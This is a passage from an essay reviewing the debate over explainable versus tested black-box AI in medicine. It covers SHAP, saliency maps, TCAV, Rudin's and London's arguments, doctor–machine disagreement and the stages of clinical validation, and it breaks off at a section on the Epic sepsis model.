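Suppose that a quarter of patients fall in each cell, so the average prediction is 12%. The patient is 70 and has a fast heart rate, so his prediction is 30%, and SHAP divides the difference of 18 percentage points between age and heart rate. The average prediction is 18% for patients aged 65 or over and 20% for patients with a fast heart rate.

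- Age: ½ × (18 − 12) + ½ × (30 − 20) = 8 points
- Heart rate: ½ × (20 − 12) + ½ × (30 − 18) = 10 points

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of inputs, about 70 trillion for a pneumonia model with 46 inputs, so SHAP programs estimate the shares. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimation methods uses a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

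The proof doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing v. A second hypothetical model ignores age and predicts 30% for a fast heart rate and 10% for a normal one. Half the patients are 65 or over, and 80% of them have a fast heart rate, compared with 20% of younger patients. The average prediction is 20% overall and 26% among the older patients. For the same 70-year-old, age gets ½ × (26 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 30) = 3 of the 10 points, although the model never uses it. *AI explainability in clinical settings needs work* describes a real case in which SHAP gave body mass index a positive importance even though the mortality model didn't use it.

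Lundberg and Lee also allow a simplification that treats the inputs as independent. A program can then fill in the unknown heart rate from all patients rather than only older ones, which correctly gives age a share of zero. But the program may have to run the model on patients who could hardly exist, such as a newborn with an adult's weight, and the outputs for such patients mean little. Cinà and colleagues note that adversaries can fool SHAP, and pass on the recommendation to keep these unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

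Even if SHAP values divide a prediction perfectly among the inputs, they describe only one model. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP values from models that performed about equally well on five public datasets, including one each on heart disease and diabetes. The explanations varied a great deal with fewer than 128 training cases and became more similar as the data grew. A researcher who wants to learn about the disease should therefore explain several good models.

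### Heat maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map can be as simple as a gradient. For each pixel, the computer calculates

∂S/∂x

which is how fast the score S for a diagnosis changes as the pixel's brightness x changes slightly. Maps of this kind tend to look noisy. *Grad-CAM* works on a late layer of the network instead, where each of many small grids records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image:

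αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th grid and Z is the number of cells in it. The weight αₖ is the average effect of that grid on the score, so the map is brightest where the patterns that favour the diagnosis are strongest. A third method, *guided backpropagation*, calculates a gradient but discards negative values along the way, which gives much sharper pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erased what the network had learned, so an explanation of its predictions should have changed completely. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that multiplies them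 by Grad-CAM, stayed the same.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

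Some methods gave mixed results, such as *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank. Its output still showed a bird's outline after several of the network's layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Such methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image itself, so the bird's outline appears whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, software that traces outlines without a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a lung highlighted may mistake it for evidence that the network based its output on the lung.

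Hatherley and colleagues cite this study as apparent support for the critics' view of post-hoc explanations in general. It supports a narrower conclusion, because Grad-CAM passed both tests and is one of the three tools most used in medicine. But passing proves little, since a map can change when the network changes and still leave out most of what matters.

Researchers have also compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* (2022) reports on a study by Saporta and colleagues in which the maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. This is a good reason not to use a heat map to find a lesion, but it is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent how the network reached its result, because a map that misses the lesion may correctly show that the network relied on a different part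 of the image.

### Testing for a concept

Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to address this limitation with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a trained network responds to a concept the user chooses.

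The user collects images that show the concept, say stripes, and a set of random images. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers at some inner layer. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two groups of lists, and the direction that leads from the random images to the striped ones becomes the concept's vector, v. For any image,

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the image's list of numbers and h is the part of the network that turns the list into a score for, say, "zebra". A positive result means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. Since even random images produce some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

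The TCAV paper tests the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the network also responded to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, which is consistent with its often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor consulted for the paper wanted the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. TCAV offers no way to do that, whereas a user of a concept bottleneck model can change the concept's score directly.

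Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with saliency maps in an experiment where they could measure how much each network relied on captions. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some wrong, then removed the captions to see how far accuracy fell. TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The workers weren't radiologists and the maps didn't include Grad-CAM, but the experiment is a more direct test of whether people can learn from a map than asking whether it looks sensible.

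A concept vector also picks up whatever else the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes. If most example photographs of laser scars came from one eye clinic, the vector might partly represent that clinic's camera. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image would score 1.

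The concept may not even lie along a clear direction in the network. Koh and colleagues predicted arthritis concepts less accurately from an ordinary knee network than with a network trained on those concepts. TCAV may therefore rate a concept as unimportant because it failed to locate that concept.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and a hospital could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%. A doctor who can't tell which group her patient is in can't trust the explanation and so, Rudin concludes, can't trust the black box either. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, accept much of the premise. They write that an explanation often can't be completely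 faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they ask only that it be faithful for inputs close to the patient's.

This is a strong argument against presenting a surrogate as a substitute for the whole model. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In the first two-input example, it is exactly true that the 70-year-old's predicted risk would be 6% if his heart rate were normal. That statement leaves out younger patients, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about them. A gradient also exactly describes the effect of tiny changes in a pixel's brightness, but few doctors want that information.

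The 90% figure is also less damaging than it sounds, because the software can run both models on every patient and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. The harder problem is a surrogate that reaches the same answer as the black box for a different reason, because comparing answers can't reveal it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica relied on such a surrogate when it analysed COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may combine age and criminal history in a way that a simple sum can't capture, in which case including race could make the surrogate fit the scores better even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

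Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term would be more accurate for a model fitted to existing records, and it would discourage people from assuming that the black box relies on the same variables as the surrogate. A doctor could still find a summary useful.

### More recent evaluations

Developers have used randomisation as a routine check since the tests by Kim and by Adebayo and their colleagues eight or nine years ago. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network, whose maps changed a good deal when the researchers randomised its learned numbers. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because it can only rule out maps that ignore the network's learned numbers.

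Recent tests of whether maps are useful for medical images have been discouraging. In the 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues, a measure of how strongly a map concentrated on the chest was worse at identifying false alarms than the network's own confidence. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of cancer detection in the gullet, recommends comparing maps with experts' markings of the lesion and checking that the maps stay stable when the image changes slightly, but not as a substitute for a clinical study.

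A further problem with heat maps of heart tracings (ECGs) is that even specialists may not know what to look for. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians saw maps from a network that inferred a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors don't know how to do. The physicians could not name any clinically meaningful part of the wave that the network consistently reacted to. An explanation would be most valuable when a network can do something doctors can't, but that is also when doctors have the least knowledge to interpret it.

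Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but agree that there is no obvious ground truth to score them against. In the caption experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by building networks whose behaviour they could check. To check a hospital's network, a team would have to change its inputs and watch the predictions, and by doing so it would already learn much of what it wanted from the explanation.

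### One patient or the whole model

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that people want explanations to build trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. They argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals for decisions about individual patients. They see thorough testing, on both the developer's own patients and outside ones, as a more direct way to achieve them, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

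To see their argument, suppose a network reports pneumonia and its heat map highlights the lower right lung. The radiologist sees a hazy patch there and concludes that the network saw it too. But the network may have reacted to a tube, the edge of the heart or the grain of the image in the same area. The map shows only the location, so the radiologist infers the reason from their own knowledge, which makes a correct answer look well founded even if the network reached it for a bad reason. *Explainability*, a teaching page on the paper, similarly says that a highlighted region leaves the viewer to decide what the explanation might be.

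A more faithful method wouldn't fully answer this objection. Hatherley and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. Someone could know exactly how a network reached a diagnosis of pneumonia and still have no reason to believe the patient has it.

They see more use for explanations in studying a model's general behaviour. Ghassemi had similarly argued in a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on a different population, while explanations can help auditors look for flaws and biases. An auditor has thousands of cases and can follow up a suspicious pattern with an experiment, as DeGrave's team did when they swapped the text on COVID-19 X-rays, but a doctor with one patient and a few minutes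 can't test an explanation this way.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited three language models, all now old, in this way. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, race and creatinine, and asked each model to estimate how well the patients' kidneys filtered blood. They fitted a standard kidney formula to the answers. An earlier version, from 2009, raised the estimate for Black patients by 16%, an adjustment medical societies have since abandoned. GPT-4 raised it by 15%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23% and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 1%.

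This surrogate avoids the weakness that Rudin sees in ProPublica's. Han and colleagues assigned race at random, so it could not stand in for age or creatinine, and a difference between Black and white patients had to come from how the model used race. The surrogate worked well for the audit, but it is a less reliable guide to the language models' answers for individual patients, because their estimates clustered around particular values while the surrogate's were smooth.

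Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so if a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the network recognised a kidney. Inputs in health records, such as body mass index and blood glucose, do have clear meanings. If an explanation lists those two inputs, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense, and can report it if it doesn't. She might also reject a prediction because the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

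The asthma case supports the use of added explanations. A faithful list of reasons from the old pneumonia networks would presumably have shown asthma as lowering risk, and a doctor would have objected at the bedside. But SHAP could have assigned part of the effect to wheezing, which would be harder to recognise as the same mistake. Records can also be unclear. In the same pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 usually meant a normal one. Added explanations work best for a short list of well-recorded inputs that don't overlap much, but a readable model is also most likely to match the black box under those conditions.

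### Ersatz understanding and useful falsehoods

Babic and colleagues think explanations can leave doctors worse off than having none. They say an after-the-fact rationale gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", because it need not be the actual reason for the prediction or even be causally connected to it. The doctor feels that she understands the black box better when she doesn't. People also like to turn scattered facts into a story. Babic and colleagues point to the many medical practices that doctors gave up after discovering that they had never worked, and they expect neat explanations of black boxes to encourage the same kind of overconfidence.

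Another complaint is that the explanations aren't robust. Similar patients should get similar explanations, but changing a few pixels may produce a very different one that even experts can't account for. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* describes this problem in heart tracings, where slight noise or movement of an electrode can shift the heat map drastically while the prediction stays the same. An unstable map may still be faithful, since the network may have switched to other features, but it is hard to see how a doctor could use it.

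Babic and colleagues also do not expect explanations to help much in assigning responsibility after a mistake. An investigator needs to know what the black box did, but a surrogate gives only an approximation. Many products also chain several black boxes together, so the investigator would have to combine several partial explanations. They are less concerned about researchers who use approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them, but they object to regulators making explanations a condition of selling a device. Such a requirement could also exclude accurate models that are too irregular to approximate.

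Hatherley and colleagues answer that even an approximation can help doctors in several ways. One is by improving their *functional understanding*, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the input changed. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. They also borrow a point from the philosopher Andrés Páez, who notes that science makes progress with idealisations that are literally false. (They cite a study of lung lesions as well, in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.)

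The comparison with science is partly fair. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it is too large to ignore, but a doctor using a LIME explanation doesn't know where it stops being accurate unless someone has measured this. Researchers can, however, test functional understanding by asking doctors to predict the model's output for new patients with and without the explanation. A hospital that accepts this defence should therefore want such a test of its own explanation tool, as well as tests of the black box.

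Babic and colleagues suggest serving the same purpose more directly by letting users change the inputs and see what the black box then predicts. A doctor who enters a lower glucose value and sees the predicted risk fall learns something true about the model without relying on a surrogate. The method is less practical for images, where it isn't obvious what to change.

Hatherley and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard, since human experts give biased and overconfident explanations too, and medicine relies on them anyway. Lipton made a similar observation about doctors. This argument is a good answer to people who reject explanations merely for being imperfect, but a colleague, unlike a heat map, can respond when somebody questions a reason.

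Their last argument is that a justification can be good without being the real reason. They imagine a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money but is actually worried about his own job. If there really is no money, his justification is still good. They admit in the same footnote that he would also refuse if the money turned up, so knowing his stated reason doesn't help anyone predict what he will do next. Likewise, a heat map might draw a radiologist's attention to a real nodule although the network had reacted to a marker in the corner. The nodule would justify a further scan for this patient, but she couldn't learn from the map that the network would react the same way to the next patient, who has the marker and no nodule.

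## The argument for trusting tested black boxes

London thinks a doctor can responsibly use a black box that gives no reasons at all, provided the right tests have shown that it works. People who find this hard to accept may be picturing an expert like a structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will stand. Engineers can do this because they know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge. Medicine is in a much weaker position, and London's argument starts there:

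1. Medical theories about causes are often wrong, and for many diseases and treatments nobody has a good theory.
2. Careful trials are therefore a better guide to what helps patients than the theories behind the treatments.
3. Doctors already rely on treatments, and on judgements of their own, that nobody can fully explain.
4. So they may also rely on a model that nobody can explain, if tests have shown that it does its job well.
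5. A less accurate model misses more disease and sends more healthy people for needless tests. Preferring it because it is readable costs some patients their health or their lives, unless readability brings a benefit that makes up for the loss.

Two of London's cases come from breast cancer. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed this was false. Doctors also treated end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. A theory about how the drugs act supported this treatment too, but the treatment harmed patients and used up scarce resources.

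London supports the third premise with the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and lithium, a mood stabiliser that is still poorly understood after half a century of use. Doctors' own judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who changes a treatment because her patient is older or sicker than the people in the trial may be unable to say exactly what she based the change on.

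McCoy and colleagues compare the demand for explanations with mechanistic reasoning, which predicts a treatment's effect from a theory of how the body works. Evidence-based medicine ranks such reasoning below statistical evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, in which doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. McCoy and colleagues think explanations are valuable only to the extent that they help a model perform better or help people trust it.

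### What the argument supports

The breast cancer cases are good evidence for testing, but they don't favour black boxes over readable models, since a readable model can go through the same trial. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a similar point about the drugs. They accept that examples like lithium count strongly against a total ban on opaque systems, but this leaves open whether readable systems have advantages of their own.

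The cases also concern a different kind of explanation from the one Rudin wants, which would let people follow the model's calculation. Nobody knows how lithium acts on the brain, but the seizure score doesn't explain how seizures arise either. Lithium is a good reply to Swartout, who wanted programs to give sound medical reasons, but a weaker one to Rudin. The argument against Rudin depends mostly on the fifth premise, which applies only where the readable model is less accurate.

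Blackman and Veerapen think readability can never improve accuracy. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. They conclude that requiring explainability has a "non-negative performance cost". This is correct, but the cost can be zero. Developers also never have the best possible model of either kind, only the best one they found with limited data, so a readable model can still be more accurate in practice, as the additive model was on the pneumonia records.

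London sets demanding requirements for using black boxes, and a high AUC on old records meets almost none of them. Regulators should limit each model to specific tasks, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and find out where it becomes inaccurate. Before routine use, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, should compare the model with existing care on clinically important outcomes. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as their patients and practices change.

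### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis, which they call *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation. Four indicators help to establish this:

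- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- *A history of use*: the record includes failures as well as successes.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge the system and its results.

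Durán and Jongsma care most about the last of these because medicine depends heavily on experts and reliability varies by institution. They note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between New York and Copenhagen.

They also argue that transparency doesn't remove the need for trust. If a second program explains the black box, the doctor needs some reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but not to the seizure score, which needs no second program.

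Durán and Jongsma's view of transparency is somewhat unclear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that the pair say reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary for reliability. *Beyond transparency* (2025) restates the theory more firmly, holding that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that the indicators of reliability lie outside the algorithm. It argues that if an algorithm labelled suspects as criminals, transparency would justify believing the label, whereas the outside indicators would show that the algorithm is unreliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which roughly means that people and AI do better together than either does alone.

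A hospital would still find the theory hard to apply. Its list of indicators doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, or whether a good test result outweighs a failed deployment at another hospital. London's conditions are more useful here because they specify the required studies.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction, and a more accurate one wouldn't settle how to weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of side effects.

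### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Véliz and colleagues doubt that algorithms are as constant as aspirin, which works the same way today as it did a century ago. They imagine a model that correctly rates uncertain cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still rates these patients' cancers as more serious, so some patients have surgery they don't need. The error is hard to notice because, after surgery, a patient whose tumour was harmless looks like one whose life was saved.

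Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would have supported the model, so researchers would have to run another. London's continued audits might also miss the error if they only compare the model's ratings with patients' outcomes after surgery. In a readable model, anyone who knew about the factory could see that the postcode still added to the predicted severity.

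Results also carry over to new settings less reliably for models than for drugs, according to a critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote. A model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model that had outperformed eye specialists during development couldn't grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

Another critic in the review says that doctors who prescribe lithium at least know which factors they weighed, and can withhold it if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a black box's training data. She can do this for age or ethnicity if the developer has published the figures, but not for differences nobody recorded, such as the lighting.

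Cinà and colleagues object that drugs are the wrong comparison. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because complex devices can fail in ways that users have to control, and Cinà and colleagues think this control requires some knowledge of how the device works inside. Durán and Jongsma answer this kind of objection with the example of MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen also defend black boxes, but they reject this example because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They instead compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a guideline isn't a black box in Rudin's sense, because a doctor can read it and see when it doesn't fit her patient.

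The radiography example does show that users need to know how a device fails. But they can learn much of this from tests, without being able to trace how the model reached any particular output. Tests can show, for instance, that a model does badly on blurred images or on images of children.

Babic and colleagues offer a more modest version of the comparison with drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind an approved drug and trust it because regulators and other experts have examined it. Economists call something that people buy on this basis a *credence good*. Doctors could trust medical AI in the same way, but how far that trust is justified depends on how good the examination is, and most AI devices sold in the US entered the market without a clinical trial.

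### What trials cost

London cites estimates that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. London takes this to show that the theories behind the drugs are worth little. But Cinà and colleagues cite the low success rate as a reason for hospitals to be wary of starting many trials of models that nobody understands. Trials are also slow and expensive, their patients are often unrepresentative, and their results can soon be out of date. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial, or help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

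How many trials this would save depends on how well people can judge plausibility. Radical mastectomy seemed plausible, and most failed drugs presumably did too. People are better at recognising some faults in a model, such as a reliance on text stamped in the corner of an X-ray. Screening for those faults makes sense, but rejecting every model with a surprising pattern would sometimes discard a real discovery.

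### From an average to one patient

Most recently, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) challenge this position in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They focus on AI that reads photographs of the retina, where the evidence for black boxes is unusually good. In real clinics, such systems detect diabetic eye disease with an AUC of about 0.96. They accept that test results and regulatory clearance are good grounds for trusting the people and institutions behind a system, but argue that these are not enough to justify relying on its output for an individual patient, because the AUC describes performance across a population.

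A model's average accuracy can hide poor results in a subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the patients in a trial. It might be right for only 45% of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients, and for 95% of the rest. The average would badly mislead a doctor whose patient belongs to that subgroup. Hanhart and Zohar add that a model's errors tend to affect whole groups in every hospital that uses it, whereas one radiologist's mistakes are more scattered.

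But the same objection applies to readable models and to drugs. About half of patients with a seizure score of 3 have seizures, and nobody can tell from the score which half a particular patient belongs to. Better testing can narrow the gap by reporting results for each subgroup, but only for subgroups that researchers think to examine.

A readable model also lets a doctor see which facts it leaves out. If a patient has just received a strong antiseizure drug, the doctor can see that the seizure score doesn't include this and lower her own estimate. With a black box that uses the whole medical record, she can't tell whether the drug is already factored in, so she might count it twice or not at all. Knowledge of the disease also helps here. *Mechanisms in clinical practice* argues that doctors need evidence about how a disease works to assess population research and decide how to treat an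 individual.

According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is enough for treating current patients, and that the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it could improve care for future ones.

### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Two equally experienced doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning and may find each other's mistakes, as *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out. A black box gives only its answer. In the survey reported in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% that the algorithm's should. The question did not specify whether the algorithm was more accurate than the doctor, but if it was, London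 would have reason to worry about these answers.

Reliabilism suggests following the model or the doctor, whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that which one is more reliable can depend on how broadly one compares them. For example, the model might be better across all patients but the doctor better with children.

A model that is more accurate than doctors overall can still often be wrong when they disagree. Suppose that a model correctly says whether a disease is present in 920 of 1,000 patients and a doctor does so in 900, and that they disagree about 100. The model must then be right in 60 of those cases and the doctor in 40. Deferring to the model is the better policy, but it will be wrong in four out of ten disagreements. A hospital could record who turns out to be right in such cases, and for which kinds of patient, without knowing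 how the model works.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* considers another option, which is to treat the doctor and the algorithm as peers and average their probabilities. If the doctor puts the chance of cancer at 2% and the algorithm puts it at 40%, the average is 21%. In a hospital that recommends a biopsy above 10%, the patient would have one. If the algorithm gets only a fifth of the weight, the result is 9.6% and she wouldn't. Averaging doesn't settle how much weight the algorithm should get, a question *The Deception of Certainty* quotes from the philosophers Grote and Berens.

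*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers asking a second doctor or letting the patient decide. Asking a second doctor is expensive and may add another subjective opinion, and patients usually can't judge between two rival authorities. The paper leaves the final responsibility with the doctor.

It is often better to look for more evidence. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would allow doctors to use a black box as a "co-pilot" if they can independently confirm its suggestions, as a writer checks a spelling program's corrections. A radiologist can check a scan again for a nodule she missed, but she can't use today's scan to confirm a prediction about next week.

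Hanhart and Zohar describe Lebovitz and colleagues' study of three radiology departments in one hospital. The radiologists in only one department properly investigated their disagreements with the software. They worked with chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. With a single X-ray of a hand, there was almost nothing further to check. The other two departments accepted the software's output without scrutiny or ignored it. Having more evidence about the patient helped the radiologists who investigated, and that evidence didn't have to come from the model.

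### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that even a correct ranking of models by accuracy may mislead a hospital, because patients benefit only if doctors use the model well. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. It is most common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Accuracy isn't every doctor's priority either. One pathologist in a study they cite wanted software only to point out suspicious areas and said "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

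A less accurate model could help more if doctors follow it more often. Suppose that doctors working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, a black box finds 92 and a readable model finds 88. If doctors follow the black box half the time and their own judgement the rest, they will find 86 on average. If they follow the readable model nine times out of ten, they will find about 87. But this advantage would disappear if doctors followed the black box in just 60% of cases. The example also assumes that doctors are no better than chance at choosing when to follow a model.

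London could accept most of this. The conditions already include a trial of clinical outcomes, which would reveal whether doctors ignore the black box, and the fifth premise makes an exception for readable models with benefits that offset their errors. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a good case against choosing a model by accuracy alone. But they claim only that a readable model may help patients more in some cases, and they haven't shown that any particular one does. They also say that designers should account for doctors' preference for readable models even if it is a prejudice. A hospital might instead try to change that preference through training, especially if the black box is much more accurate.

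### Decisions that belong to the patient

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two accounts of when a doctor may use a black box's output. On the *Validation View*, the black box need only have passed the tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the *Explanation View*, the doctor must also have a post-hoc explanation of why the black box produced that output. Holm allows that validation may sometimes be enough but defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients should make together.

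The main example is a black box that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts and lists the likely side effects. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient therefore lacks information she needs for an informed choice. Evidence alone can't settle the choice anyway, since she may care a great deal about an activity that the operation would prevent.

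The patient needs more than a recommendation, but she may mainly need to know her chances of survival and the likely harms under each option. Trials can estimate these without explaining the black box. An explanation could also mislead her. In the era of radical mastectomy, a surgeon could have given a patient a clear but false reason for the operation.

Véliz and colleagues point out that a system that recommends a treatment may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth an extra year of life. The patient can't find these assumptions in a black box, and survival figures don't solve that problem. Durán and Jongsma suggest having the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This would help, but the ranking could contain the same assumptions. A system that only predicted the outcome of each treatment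 would leave more of the weighing to the patient.

### Rationing

Babic and colleagues prefer trials to explanations, except when a model allocates scarce treatments. They think accuracy matters more than understanding when a model diagnoses an irregular heartbeat, but they would allocate dialysis machines with a readable model, even a less accurate one, so that the rules and reasons are fixed in advance.

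The two cases differ because patients don't compete for a diagnosis. The doctor and the patient both want the right answer. When a hospital refuses someone dialysis, another patient gets the machine, and the person refused has a claim to know why and to challenge the reason. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments don't establish a general need for explanations, but that fairness and fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make decisions on their own. They would still let a person use a black box's score when allocating care, because patients could appeal against that person's decision. Such an appeal works if the person has reasons to give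 besides the score. If a committee refused dialysis mainly because of the score, the patient would have nothing specific to dispute.

A readable rule can still be unfair. The 2009 kidney formula openly raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could have put them further back in a queue for dialysis. Critics could at least see the adjustment and argue against it. A less accurate rule also harms patients, because some dialysis machines will go to people who need them less, so a hospital that chooses one should measure how much accuracy it gives up.

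## What clinical validation shows and where it stops

London would let doctors rely on a black box that has passed the right tests. People call a model "validated" after anything from a calculation on old records to a trial with 100,000 patients, so the word alone means little. Each step in this table can expose a fault that the cheaper steps above it would miss:

| Step | What happens | What it can expose |
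|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The developer tests the model on patients it kept out of training | Memorised training cases |
| External validation | Researchers test it on records from other hospitals or years | Reliance on local habits, equipment or shortcuts |
| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Data that arrive late or incomplete in a live system |
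| Prospective study in use | Staff see the scores, and researchers follow patients from then on | Too many alarms, or staff who ignore them |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets care with the tool | Apparent benefits that would have come without it |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps comparing predictions with outcomes | Faults that develop later |

A widely used sepsis model did well on the first step and badly on the second.

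### The Epic sepsis model

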